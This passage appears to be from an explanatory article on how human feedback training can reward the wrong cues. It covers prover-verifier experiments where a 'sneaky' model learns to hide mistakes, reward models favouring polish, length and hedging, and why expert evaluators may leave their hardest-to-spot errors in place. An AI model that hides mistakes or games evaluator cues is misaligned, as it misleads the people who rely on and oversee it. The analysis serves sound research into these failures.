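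The verifier can also go back to relying on surface cues. With a different reward, it did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise sneaky solutions by style without learning to find mistakes.

The researchers also tried rewarding solutions only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary RLHF does with a reward model. The contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds, but this result came from a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed. The contractors' results for the sneaky solutions have the same weakness. Their accuracy on those solutions fell as training continued, which suggests that the process also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

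### Expert evaluators

Developers could try to solve the problem by hiring domain experts as evaluators. None of these studies compared versions of the same model trained on experts' judgments and on novices' judgments, so what follows is inference.

Using experts as evaluators should at least strengthen the reward for being right. A physics teacher might rate the correctness of the right answer about the carts at 0.95 and the wrong one at 0.1. With the same values of a and b as before, the right, plain answer scores 2.1 and the wrong, polished one scores 1.1.

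But polish still adds the same 0.7 to an answer's score, so the polished answer scores higher when the teacher compares two right answers, or two answers to a question she can't settle. An expert whose better evidence outweighs polish can judge the carts correctly and still teach the reward model to favour polish. Only experts who discount polish, bringing b close to zero, would remove this pressure. Even then, the reward model might learn to favour polish if the answers they preferred happened to be more polished.

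Experts might also reward different cues. In Wu and Aji's study, graduates favoured longer answers more than crowd workers did when rating helpfulness, so training on expert approval could make answers even longer. Physicians who thought a source supported an AI system's answer were more likely to accept the answer, so training on their approval could reward citations that merely look relevant.

Some experts may prefer careful hedging, which a model could also learn to imitate. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred response was politer and also happened to contain 37 per cent more hedges. After training, the correlation between the model's preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. If experts favoured hedged answers in general, a model might learn to hedge whether or not it was likely to be wrong, and readers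 could not use its hedges to judge which answers to doubt.

Training on expert approval could also leave the errors that experts are worst at finding. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which experts would catch 80. Training on their judgments eliminates 72 of those 80 but none of the 20 they miss. Experts would then accept 20 of the remaining 28 wrong answers, so the share they accept would rise from 20 to 71 per cent even though they judge answers the same way as before. Because they would notice only eight errors, they would think the model almost never made mistakes. To find the remaining errors, developers would need questions with known answers, or evaluators with more time or different knowledge.
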